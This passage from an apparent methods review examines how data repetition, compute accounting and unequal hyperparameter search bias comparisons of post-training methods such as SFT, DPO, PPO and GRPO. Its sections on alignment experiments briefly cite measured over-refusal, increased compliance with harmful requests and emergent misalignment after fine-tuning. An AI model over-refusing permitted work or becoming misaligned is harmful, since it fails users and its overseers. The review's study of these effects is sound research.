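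O'Neill and colleagues suggest that more examples and fewer repeats would have preserved instruction following. Their larger datasets, of 10,000 and 15,000 examples, give only indirect evidence for this. Going from one to four epochs on these datasets lowered IFEval scores in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average, but again the number of training steps rose too. They report no IFEval comparison between fresh and repeated examples at an equal number of example passes.

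### Reconciling the two studies

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Pretrained only | Probably instruction-tuned |
| Training responses | Long chains of thought | Task outputs averaging about 170 to 3,000 tokens |
| Unique examples | 200 to 51,200 | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Epochs | 1 to 256 | 1 to 8 |
| Result at equal updates | Repetition improves benchmark accuracy | Fresh examples improve validation loss |
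| Test of general ability | MMLU | IFEval |

The difference in metrics explains much of the conflict. In both studies, validation loss got worse with many epochs while performance on the trained task held or improved. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that repetition also raised the loss in pretraining, at every model size, when the token budget was fixed. With two epochs the penalty could be negligible, but with 32 the loss was 1.6 to 3.7 times as high.

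Repetition probably brought such large gains in one study because the responses were long. A model learning to write thousands of tokens of reasoning may need many passes over the data before it reliably reaches a conclusion. Repetition has less room to help with 170-token replies to support requests, because finishing a reply that short doesn't pose the same difficulty.

The effect of repeating data depends on the form of the response as well as its length. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on chains of arithmetic operations and tested them on longer chains. When each step of the training solutions combined two operations but still wrote both out, 64 epochs on 6,000 examples gave better results than one epoch. When the solutions skipped operations altogether, the 64 epochs made the models worse. For both kinds of solution,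 training once on 384,000 different examples gave better results than training 64 times on 6,000, with the same number of updates.

That last result suggests that repetition may work best when the model already has the underlying skill. Kopiczko and colleagues also suggest that their training brought out abilities the pretrained models already had. The pattern is not universal, though. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) found that small, repeated datasets beat larger ones at a fixed training budget on three tasks, including finding greatest common divisors.

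The starting models are the most likely explanation for the conflict over general abilities. In Ren and colleagues' matched comparison, a pretrained model that started at 64.2% on IFEval lost 0.8 points with repeated examples and 4.4 with fresh ones. O'Neill and colleagues' Qwen3-8B had probably been through instruction training, so its score had further to fall. It started much higher than the pretrained version, which scored only 54.8% in Ren and colleagues' tests, even under a more lenient scoring rule. The extra steps in the longer runs are the other strong candidate. Separating these explanations would take a grid like Kopiczko and colleagues', run on an instruction-tuned model with both short and long responses.

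### Damage that appears after further training

Repetition can also cause harm that tests at the end of the run don't detect. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Every arm used 140 updates of 32 examples. One arm repeated 579 solutions about eight times each, and another used 4,480 solutions once each. A third arm repeated the same 579 problems about eight times each but with a different solution each time, to separate the effect of repeated text from that of having few problems.

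Sheikh then trained all three arms on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics, either for one epoch or for 20 updates at three times the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on held-out competition problems:

| Arm | Before instruction tuning | After one epoch | After 20 updates at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
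| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The arms looked the same until the later training, and then only the arm with repeated text lost accuracy. The third arm shows that the number of problems was not the cause. The effect went in the same direction in two further training runs, but its size varied widely. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost skill.

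The arms received equal updates but moved different distances from the original model. Sheikh estimated the KL divergence from the original model, on that model's own solutions, at 0.111 per token for the arm with repeated solutions and close to zero for the other two. The divergence doesn't fully explain the fragility, because a model trained without repetition, on solutions chosen to make it more confident, moved three-quarters as far and lost almost nothing.

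When training taught the model a procedure it couldn't carry out within the token limit, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition immediately reduced accuracy. The arm trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9% of held-out problems, compared with 66.3% for the arm trained on each solution once.

### Consequences for alignment experiments

Safety datasets are often small and repeated. *Safety Tax*, for example, used 1,000 examples for five epochs. A competing method or a baseline may be trained on a much larger dataset only once or twice. Matching the number of updates would not remove this difference, which could bias a comparison in several ways.

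Repetition could make a safety dataset look unusually effective. If a model learns a response format only after several passes, a small dataset repeated for many epochs may beat a large one used for a single epoch, and readers may credit the small dataset's quality. Repetition could also make a dataset look less effective. Repeating the arithmetic solutions that skipped operations made the models worse on new problems, and refusals that skip all reasoning somewhat resemble those solutions. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeating such refusals has the same effect.

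Repetition could also raise or lower the measured tax. At an equal number of updates, it reduced the losses on MMLU and IFEval in pretrained models, so a small repeated safety set might appear to reduce capabilities less than a large one. But most alignment interventions start from models that already follow instructions, and there is less evidence about those. Sheikh's results also suggest that a model could pass every capability test after safety training and still lose a tested skill the next time someone fine-tunes it. Safety behaviour learned from repeated text might be equally fragile.

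A benign control should match the intervention in unique examples and epochs as well as updates. If the safety arm trains on 1,000 examples for five epochs and the control trains on 5,000 for one, the difference between their results includes any effect of repetition.

Even when trained for the same number of epochs, methods can differ in how much data they repeat. By the third epoch of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the SFT and on-policy distillation students had both trained on the same prompts three times, but only the SFT student had trained on the same answers three times.

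### A grid of epochs and unique examples

The effects of repetition, variety and training length can be separated by crossing epochs with unique examples. Each cell below shows the number of example passes in one run:

| Unique examples | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |

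Moving right along a row repeats the same data more times, which adds training steps. Moving down a column adds distinct examples while repetition stays fixed, which also adds steps. Moving diagonally from bottom left to top right keeps the number of steps fixed, with fewer distinct examples repeated more times. At a batch size of 32, each of the three runs with 16,000 example passes takes 500 steps.

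A limited search turned up no alignment study that has run such a grid. Several studies vary one side of it:

| Study | What it varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety for Whom?* (2026) | 1 to 12 epochs | Longer training could reduce over-refusal but increase compliance with harmful requests |
| *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) | 256 to 2,048 safety examples | Training on explanations alone always gave fewer false refusals than training on refusal statements |
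| *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) | Number of safety examples | Safety gains diminished and over-refusal rose |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 safety examples | Reasoning ability stayed stable |

An epoch sweep on a fixed dataset increases repetition and training steps together, so it can't separate their effects. The defence in *BLOCK-EM*, for instance, might also have failed in an equally long run on fresh data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, emergent misalignment appeared within a single epoch on 5,400 examples, so repetition can't have been necessary there.

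The smallest useful version of the grid is one diagonal: 1,000 examples for 16 epochs, 4,000 for four and 16,000 for one, each with a benign control matched on examples and epochs. Each run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. Researchers should test at least two learning rates, since the best rate may depend on repetition. Another arm, with 1,000 prompts and a new response at every pass, would show whether any effect comes from repeated text or from having few prompts. Researchers should also record how many answers each model finishes, and repeat the tests after a short stage of unrelated fine-tuning.

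Each cell also needs several seeds. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to eight percentage points in over-refusal, which could easily hide a modest effect of repetition.

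## Comparing reinforcement learning with offline methods

RL and offline methods such as DPO can start from the same model and prompts and still use very different amounts of compute. Several claims in alignment research depend on comparing the two, including the claim that RL makes a model forget less. If a comparison doesn't account for compute, gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from the algorithm.

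### Where the compute goes

PPO trains a second model, called a value model or critic, to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn. Comparing the actual reward with this prediction helps identify which tokens contributed to it. GRPO has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is closer to SFT. The model writes many responses to each prompt, an automatic check keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to imitate them.

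The table gives the compute for each stage in multiples of NL, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens in a prompt plus one response. Producing or scoring a token takes 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N. The figures ignore attention and assume that every model has N parameters.

| Method | Producing responses | Scoring them | Reference model | Value model | Updating weights | Total FLOPs |
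|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | – | – | 6 | 6NL × En |
| RFT | 2 | – | – | – | 6 | 2NL × M + 6NL × EA |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | – | 6 | 16NL × EP |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 20NL × M |
| GRPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 12NL × M |

E is the number of epochs, n the number of SFT examples, M the number of sampled responses, A the number of those that RFT keeps, and P the number of preference pairs. DPO's total is 16NL per pair because each pair has two responses. The totals for PPO and GRPO assume one training pass over each rollout. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs neither a reward model nor a reference model, and its total falls to 8NL × M.

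Published compute estimates sometimes leave out a stage. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model's weights instead of computing gradients. It estimates GRPO's compute as 8NL per response, counting one forward pass through the model, one through the reference model and one backward pass. But the model normally needs two forward passes, one to write the response and one to train on it, which makes the total 10NL. With that correction, evolution strategies used about 3.0 times as much compute as GRPO, rather than the reported 3.7.

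Larger omissions tend to come from work done before the main training run. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) breaks down the compute for PPO, GRPO and DPO much as the table above does, and it lists none for DPO's generation because that happens before training starts. But generating and judging the responses still takes compute. For Tülu 3, the open recipe from 2024, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt from different models, had GPT-4o rate them on four qualities, and kept one pair. If the four models had N parameters each, generating the responses would take 8NL per pair, half as much as an epoch of DPO on that pair, not counting the compute for GPT-4o's ratings.

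PPO has a similar, easily overlooked compute requirement when it uses a learned reward model. Training that model on preference pairs takes another 12NL per pair per epoch. Evaluation can also require substantial compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), evaluation took about 29% of the GPU-hours spent on training and evaluation.

Whether to count the compute used for preference data and reward models depends on the developer's situation. A developer who downloads a public preference dataset doesn't have to generate its responses, but one who builds the dataset has to generate all of them. For the second developer, leaving out the compute used to build the dataset understates DPO's total. Leaving out the compute used for the reward model likewise understates PPO's.

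FLOPs can also be a poor guide to running time. A model generates its response one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished response together during training. By the formula, generation accounts for a quarter of GRPO's FLOPs when a program supplies the reward. But in the experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), where models complete tasks by running commands in a terminal, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours.

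Measured runtimes show the same gap between offline methods and RL. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three epochs took 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100 GPU. DPO therefore took 3.0 times as long as SFT, close to the 2.7 that the formula predicts. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, five to ten times as much as DPO.

### Equal rollouts, unequal training

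One explanation for RL's success is that it selects useful training data automatically. In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing if the responses in its group are all right or all wrong, so the model effectively trains on prompts of intermediate difficulty. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with RFT on the same prompts to find out whether RFT could do as well with the same data.

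Chaudhry used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then report a single result such as their count or median. The three prompt sets were 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the original model had answered correctly between one and seven times out of eight.

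For RFT, the original model wrote 192 responses to each prompt before training began, and the trained model then imitated the correct ones for several epochs. For GRPO, the current model wrote eight responses to each of eight prompts at every one of 300 steps, a total of 19,200. The table shows averages over three seeds, with RFT first in each pair:

| Prompts | Rollouts | Steps | Training tokens | Test accuracy | GRPO's lead (points) |
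|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19,200 / 19,200 | 6,920 / 300 | 47.2M / 12.4M | 65.9% / 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 19,200 / 19,200 | 1,992 / 300 | 15.9M / 23.0M | 69.6% / 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 14,016 / 19,200 | 1,664 / 300 | 13.4M / 20.6M | 66.9% / 77.8% | 10.9 |

Chaudhry deliberately left the steps and tokens unequal. GRPO trains once on every response, including the failures, while RFT trains repeatedly on only the successes. Those differences are part of what the experiment was meant to compare, and matching the token counts would have changed at least one of the methods.

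The results also limit how much of GRPO's lead the mismatch could explain. On the easy prompts, RFT trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO, and on the mixed prompts it trained on about a third fewer. GRPO won both times by a similar margin, so a larger token budget can't explain its lead in general. The extra rollouts on the curated prompts can't explain most of the 10.9-point lead there either, because GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points when the number of rollouts was equal.

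Chaudhry ran a hyperparameter search only for RFT, trying three learning rates and three numbers of epochs on each prompt set, 27 runs in all, and keeping the settings with the best validation accuracy. GRPO used one recipe, largely taken from earlier work. The search was meant to rule out the objection that GRPO had beaten a badly tuned baseline. Because this imbalance favours RFT, it strengthens the conclusion that GRPO did better, though tuning GRPO as well might have widened the gap.

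Even after tuning, RFT hardly improved on the original model, which scored 67.3%. One likely reason is that the model's successes were mostly on easy prompts. Of the 7,961 correct responses that RFT kept from the mixed set, only 595 were for hard prompts, although 34 of the set's 100 prompts were hard. Limiting the number of responses kept per prompt might have helped, but Chaudhry did not test this.

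RFT may also have trailed GRPO because its data came from the original model and never changed. To test this, Chaudhry ran RFT on the curated prompts in three rounds, with the latest model writing the responses for each round. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, comparisons within groups, higher learning rate, extra rollouts or much fresher data (it drew new responses 300 times).

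The 30% figure is uncertain. The three-round version also took more steps than ordinary RFT (1,963 against 1,664) and kept more responses. Re-evaluating one model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, not much less than the 3.2-point gain. Chaudhry also points to earlier studies in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it used new responses from the current model at every iteration. The experiment is therefore good evidence against sampling once from the original model on this task, but much weaker evidence against filtered fine-tuning in general.

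### Estimating the compute for the mixed prompts

Equal rollouts do not imply equal compute. The estimate below for one run of each method on the mixed prompts rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 4 billion parameters, and attention and the small LoRA adapters add nothing.
- The published token counts include prompts.
- Training with LoRA takes 4N operations per token instead of 6N, because it skips the derivatives for the frozen weights.
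- GRPO needs no reward, reference or value model, because a program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty. It also makes no separate pass to recompute the probabilities of its rollouts.
- RFT's 19,200 initial responses averaged 750 tokens. Chaudhry does not give this figure. The correct responses averaged about 500, and the failures were probably longer.

RFT then takes 2N × 14.4 million operations to generate its responses and 4N × 15.9 million to train on the correct ones, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. GRPO generates and trains on all 23.0 million tokens, which takes 6N × 23.0 million operations, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This is about 1.5 times as much compute as RFT uses.

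The ratio isn't very sensitive to the average length of the initial responses, which is the least certain assumption. It would be 1.7 if they averaged 500 tokens and 1.4 if they averaged 1,000. If the token counts leave out prompts of about 150 tokens, the ratio falls to roughly 1.3, because RFT processes each prompt again in every epoch. Using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA would raise the totals to about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ and 7.4 × 10¹⁷, but the ratio would still be 1.5.

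GRPO's wasted compute matters more. In the mixed arm, the share of GRPO groups whose responses all received the same reward rose from under 30% at the start to over 60% by the end. These groups contribute nothing to the update, so skipping them would save nearly half of GRPO's training compute and bring its total down to about the same as RFT's.

The comparison also looks different once it includes all three seeds and the search:

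| Mixed prompts | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, one run (estimate) | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training GPU-hours, three runs | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| GPU-hours with search and evaluation | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Training FLOPs, three runs and the search (estimate) | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

For the selected runs, GRPO took 3.9 times as many GPU-hours as RFT, partly because generation is slow and partly because RFT's hours leave out its initial sampling, which Chaudhry recorded separately. With the search and evaluation included, the two methods took almost the same number of GPU-hours. The RFT project used about twice as many FLOPs as the GRPO project because it included eight extra configurations.

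RFT would probably not have caught up with GRPO by using more compute to repeat the same responses. The search included three runs of eight epochs on the mixed prompts, each using about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, slightly more than GRPO. They scored between 57% and 66% on the validation problems, while the selected four-epoch run scored 67%. Small differences mean little with only 100 validation problems, but none of these runs suggests a nine-point gain. Using the extra compute to train on new responses from an improving model might have worked better.

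### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the best-known early comparison of the two methods, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave both the same preference data. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 examples from each. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the preference pairs, then had the policy model write new responses to the same prompts.

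PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. It did better in coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5). The table shows the average over all tests and the safety score separately:

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
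| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average, but this advantage came from Chatbot Arena, whose data made both models much less safe than the original model, which scored 91.8. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. PPO may therefore limit the damage from bad preference data, but these results don't show that it makes models safer in general.

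DPO and PPO were trained on the same data, but PPO used more compute. For one epoch of each training stage and one rollout per prompt, the formulas give 16NL per pair for DPO and 32NL for PPO, including the reward model. Ivison and colleagues acknowledged that DPO used less compute, but they did not give it a larger budget. Some or all of PPO's 0.7-point advantage could therefore come from the extra compute, though nobody has shown that DPO would have improved with it.

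Tülu 3 made a similar comparison later in 2024, and PPO's average score was only slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as many machine-hours. That is far more than the twofold difference in FLOPs above, probably because generation is slow and the runs may have processed different numbers of responses. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more compute or tuning might improve PPO. They chose DPO for learning from preferences and kept PPO for tasks with answers a program could check.

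These two results used different base models, data and settings, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both are compatible with PPO being slightly better at its best settings and DPO being the better use of a small budget. Testing that would require running each method at several budgets.

### Comparisons at matched compute

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using the same software, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule for each method. Compute was not matched, as each RL job ran on two GPUs and each offline job on one. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. But on MATH, a harder test, all five methods compared were within 0.54 points of each other, and at 0.5 billion parameters DPO was slightly ahead. Li gives no RL results for the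 larger models, so the 8.9-point lead over DPO has been shown for only one model size and one test.

The closest thing to a matched comparison of major alignment algorithms is between PPO and GRPO. Wei and colleagues trained models with both, using different batch sizes, and plotted test scores against estimated H100 GPU-hours. In the terminal experiments, PPO with batches of 128 rollouts matched GRPO with batches of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18–29% less compute. In mathematics, too, PPO did better at small compute budgets but lost this advantage at larger ones.

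A critic makes each rollout more informative, which helps when there are few rollouts. With a large batch, GRPO's group averages become reliable enough that the critic adds little for the extra compute it requires. An experiment at a single budget would have shown only half of this pattern, and either method could have appeared more efficient depending on the budget chosen.

The estimates include generation, training of both models and copying the updated weights, but not the processor time that the terminal tasks used. They cover each run's own steps, so they also appear to exclude the critic's pretraining, which the PPO runs shared. That pretraining used 16,000 rollouts, compared with 25,600 for the 91-hour run. Adding all of it to that run might raise the total to around 150 hours, still well below GRPO's 342. The terminal results come from one training seed per configuration.

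Two reasonable measures of compute can give different stopping points. *SOPO* (2026) introduces an RL method for finding unsupported passages in a model's answers and compares it with GRPO. Over 632 steps, the new method used 19% more FLOPs than GRPO but only 11% more GPU-hours. Matching the compute of GRPO's full run therefore meant stopping the new method at step 531 by FLOPs or step 571 by GPU-hours. The new method led by about three points either way, so the choice of measure did not affect the ranking.

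There seems to be no published comparison of DPO with PPO or GRPO at matched FLOPs or GPU-hours that also includes the resources needed for the preference data and the reward model. The evidence that online RL beats DPO comes from experiments with equal data and unequal compute. They support using RL when good feedback is scarce and compute is plentiful, but they don't establish which method makes better use of a fixed amount of compute.

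### What each kind of matching measures

| What is equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which method gets more from these tasks? | Responses per prompt, feedback and compute |
| Rollouts | Which makes better use of the same number of sampled responses? | Which model wrote them, how many contribute and how often they repeat |
| Labels | Which gets more from the same amount of feedback? | Rollouts and compute |
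| FLOPs | Which gives a better model for the same arithmetic? | Running time and the cost of feedback |
| GPU-hours | Which gives a better model for the same use of this hardware? | Software efficiency and the cost of feedback |
| Wall-clock time | Which finishes a better model by the deadline? | The number of GPUs |

Matching the number of labels makes sense when people supply the feedback, because labeling then costs far more than training. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* that human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 per example, while training costs between $0.00002 per example for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model and $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter one. Synthetic labels cost about $0.001 each, so the cost of training is no longer negligible. Training nine DPO configurations of the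 larger model would cost $0.0027 per example, more than the label.

Methods given the same number of labels can use them very differently. PPO can train a reward model on 10,000 labelled pairs and then use it to score any number of new rollouts, while DPO has only those pairs to train on. If PPO performs better, it has made better use of the labels, possibly by using much more compute.

Collecting fresh data takes more resources when every new response needs its own label, but it may be worth it. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared two versions of DPO for predicting protein structures, with an equal number of calls to the program that scored each prediction. In the online version, the current model kept producing new predictions to compare. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the online version reached 0.71 with 1,000 calls, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57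 at every budget. With 100 calls, the two versions scored almost the same. The same pattern may not hold for language models, but the result shows why a DPO arm with a larger budget needs some way to use it other than repeating old pairs.

Wall-clock time depends most on the equipment. Doubling the number of GPUs can nearly halve the time without changing the FLOPs, so a paper that reports only hours should also give the number and type of GPUs. Even matched GPU-hours may cover only the final run. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave several ways of adjusting GRPO's settings during training the same limit of 9.60 GPU-hours per seed. Including the work needed to choose those settings, its own method took 10.56 GPU-hours per seed and two rivals took about 40, because they train a population of models to produce one.

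## Unequal hyperparameter search

Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose before a run, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and DPO's β. Researchers usually try several configurations of each method and report the best. A method's search budget is the number of configurations tried and the compute they use. Even if two arms' final runs match in steps, tokens and compute, the comparison can be unfair because one arm had 21 tries and the other had four.

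### The best of many tries

Let F(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen configuration scores x or less. The best of n independent configurations scores x or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The expected value of the best score is therefore

E[best of n] = ∫ x · n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx,

where f is the density of a single score. If single scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes μ + e(n)σ, and e(n) depends only on the number of tries:

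| Tries (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.89 | 2.25 |

If scores vary across configurations with a standard deviation of two points, the best of four configurations scores about 2.1 points above the mean and the best of 21 about 3.8. The larger search therefore gains about 1.7 points even if the method is no better.

An advantage of that size can hide a real alignment tax or make one appear where none exists. If a team tries 21 configurations of an aligned model and four of its benign control, and picks each winner by its mathematics score, the comparison will on average hide a real tax of 1.7 points. If the budgets are reversed, harmless alignment data will on average appear to lower the score by 1.7 points. The original model has no configurations to search, so comparing it with the best of many aligned runs also tends to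 understate the tax.

Real searches depart from this formula. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to score alike, so trying 21 of them helps less than 21 independent draws would. If most configurations score close to a ceiling and a few fail badly, extra tries also stop helping sooner than they would if scores were normally distributed. The formula gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, but subtracting 1.7 points from a published result would be a mistake.

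### Lucky scores and better settings

Part of the gain from a larger search is luck. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of two points, and that of the resulting variance of 4, 2 comes from real differences between configurations, 1 from the random seed and 1 from the choice of test questions. If scores are normally distributed, each source contributes to the winner's expected advantage in proportion to its share of the variance.

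| How the team measures the two winners | Expected advantage of 21 tries over four |
|---|---|
| On the questions used to choose them | 1.7 points |
| On new questions | 1.3 points |
| On new questions, after retraining with new seeds | 0.9 points |

Testing the chosen model on new questions removes the gain that came from luck on the original test. It leaves the gain from a lucky seed, because the chosen weights really are slightly better, but retraining with a new seed removes that too. The other 0.9 points come from better settings. A developer can rely on them, but they are not evidence of a better method, since the other arm might have gained as much from 17 more tries.

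In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) ran a comparison that has both problems. They trained Falcon2, an 11-billion-parameter model, to prefer correct steps in mathematics solutions to corrupted ones, using DPO and three alternatives (IPO, KTO and ORPO). They concluded that the alternatives were no better than DPO, even after "extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately".

| Method | What they searched | Accuracy on GSM8K |
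|---|---|---|
| DPO | Learning rate, warm-up, optimiser, epochs and β | 58.9% |
| IPO | β | 56.4% |
| ORPO | Its weighting term (six values) and the learning rate (three values) | 55.4% |
| KTO | β | 54.6% |

IPO and KTO were run with the learning rate and number of epochs that had worked best for DPO. ORPO's best run used the smallest value tried for each of its two settings, including a learning rate 800 times lower than DPO's. That run may hardly have changed the model, which scored 54.7% before any training.

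Lahlou and colleagues also scored their sweeps on the same GSM8K test questions they used for the final results. With 1,319 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, though all configurations share part of that error because they answer the same questions. Both the unequal search and the reused questions could have made DPO look better than it is. It is unknown whether the alternatives would have matched DPO with equal tuning.

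### Performance as a function of search budget

Since the best score depends on the number of tries, one remedy is to report it for every number of tries up to the number made. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a way to do this without training any more models. After N random trials, sort the validation scores from lowest to highest as v₁, …, v_N. The expected best of n trials is then approximately

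Σ vᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ],

where the bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n draws from the N scores. If five trials scored 60, 61, 62, 64 and 68, the estimate is 63.0 for one trial, 64.5 for two and 66.5 for five.

The last figure is lower than the 68 that the search found because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. For two trials, the alternative averages the better score over all ten pairs of different trials, which gives 64.9 instead of 64.5.

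These curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a small neural network on rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. Reporting only the best results, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, would have hidden logistic regression's advantage with few trials.

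Readers can rarely correct for unequal search themselves. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% stated the number of hyperparameter trials. They also estimated that matching the published score of one reading-comprehension model would take about 55 random trials, or 18 days on one GPU, though the original paper mentioned no such search.

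Unequal search budgets make a result ambiguous only when the method with the larger budget wins, because the cause could then be the method, the budget or both. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tries would not reverse the result. Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with filtered fine-tuning avoids this ambiguity, because the 27-run search went to the method that lost.

### Ease of tuning as part of a method's value

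Giving every method the same number of hyperparameter trials still favours some methods over others. In an invented example, method E has a higher peak score than method F but is much more sensitive to its settings. Scores across settings are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 for E, and a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 1 for F.

| Expected best score after | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 10 tries | 21 tries |
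|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method E | 50.0 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Method F | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

F is better when only one or two runs are possible, the methods tie at four runs, and E is better after that. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that this ease of tuning is a property of the method and that a benchmark should measure it. They study optimisers, and define an optimiser as a rule for updating the weights together with a probability distribution over the rule's hyperparameters. Anyone who proposes a new rule should therefore also state which settings are likely to work.

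In a comparison on nine tasks, the optimiser Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every search budget. Variants of stochastic gradient descent did about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters did even worse at small budgets, but came within 2–3% of tuning the learning rate alone as the budget grew.

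These results depend on the distributions used to sample the settings. Sivaprasad and colleagues fitted those distributions to an earlier, wide search over the same benchmark suite, keeping settings that performed within 20% of the best, and did not count that search toward any method's budget. Their argument also matters less to a developer who will tune a model once and serve it to millions of people, since that developer can pay for 50 tries and should care most about the best result. For a small team, or for a method that must work on many models, performance after only a few tries is more relevant.

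### How much tuning explained in pretraining

The clearest measurements of this bias come from outside alignment. Papers introducing alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimiser, have claimed pretraining speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. A speedup of 2 means reaching the same loss with half as many training tokens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) retested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

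Many of the earlier papers had used the same training recipe for their AdamW baseline. Changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A rival optimizer could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over the old baseline while being no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimiser by the same procedure. They started from settings close to those in the optimiser's original paper, varied one hyperparameter at a time, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For larger runs, they searched again only over the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.

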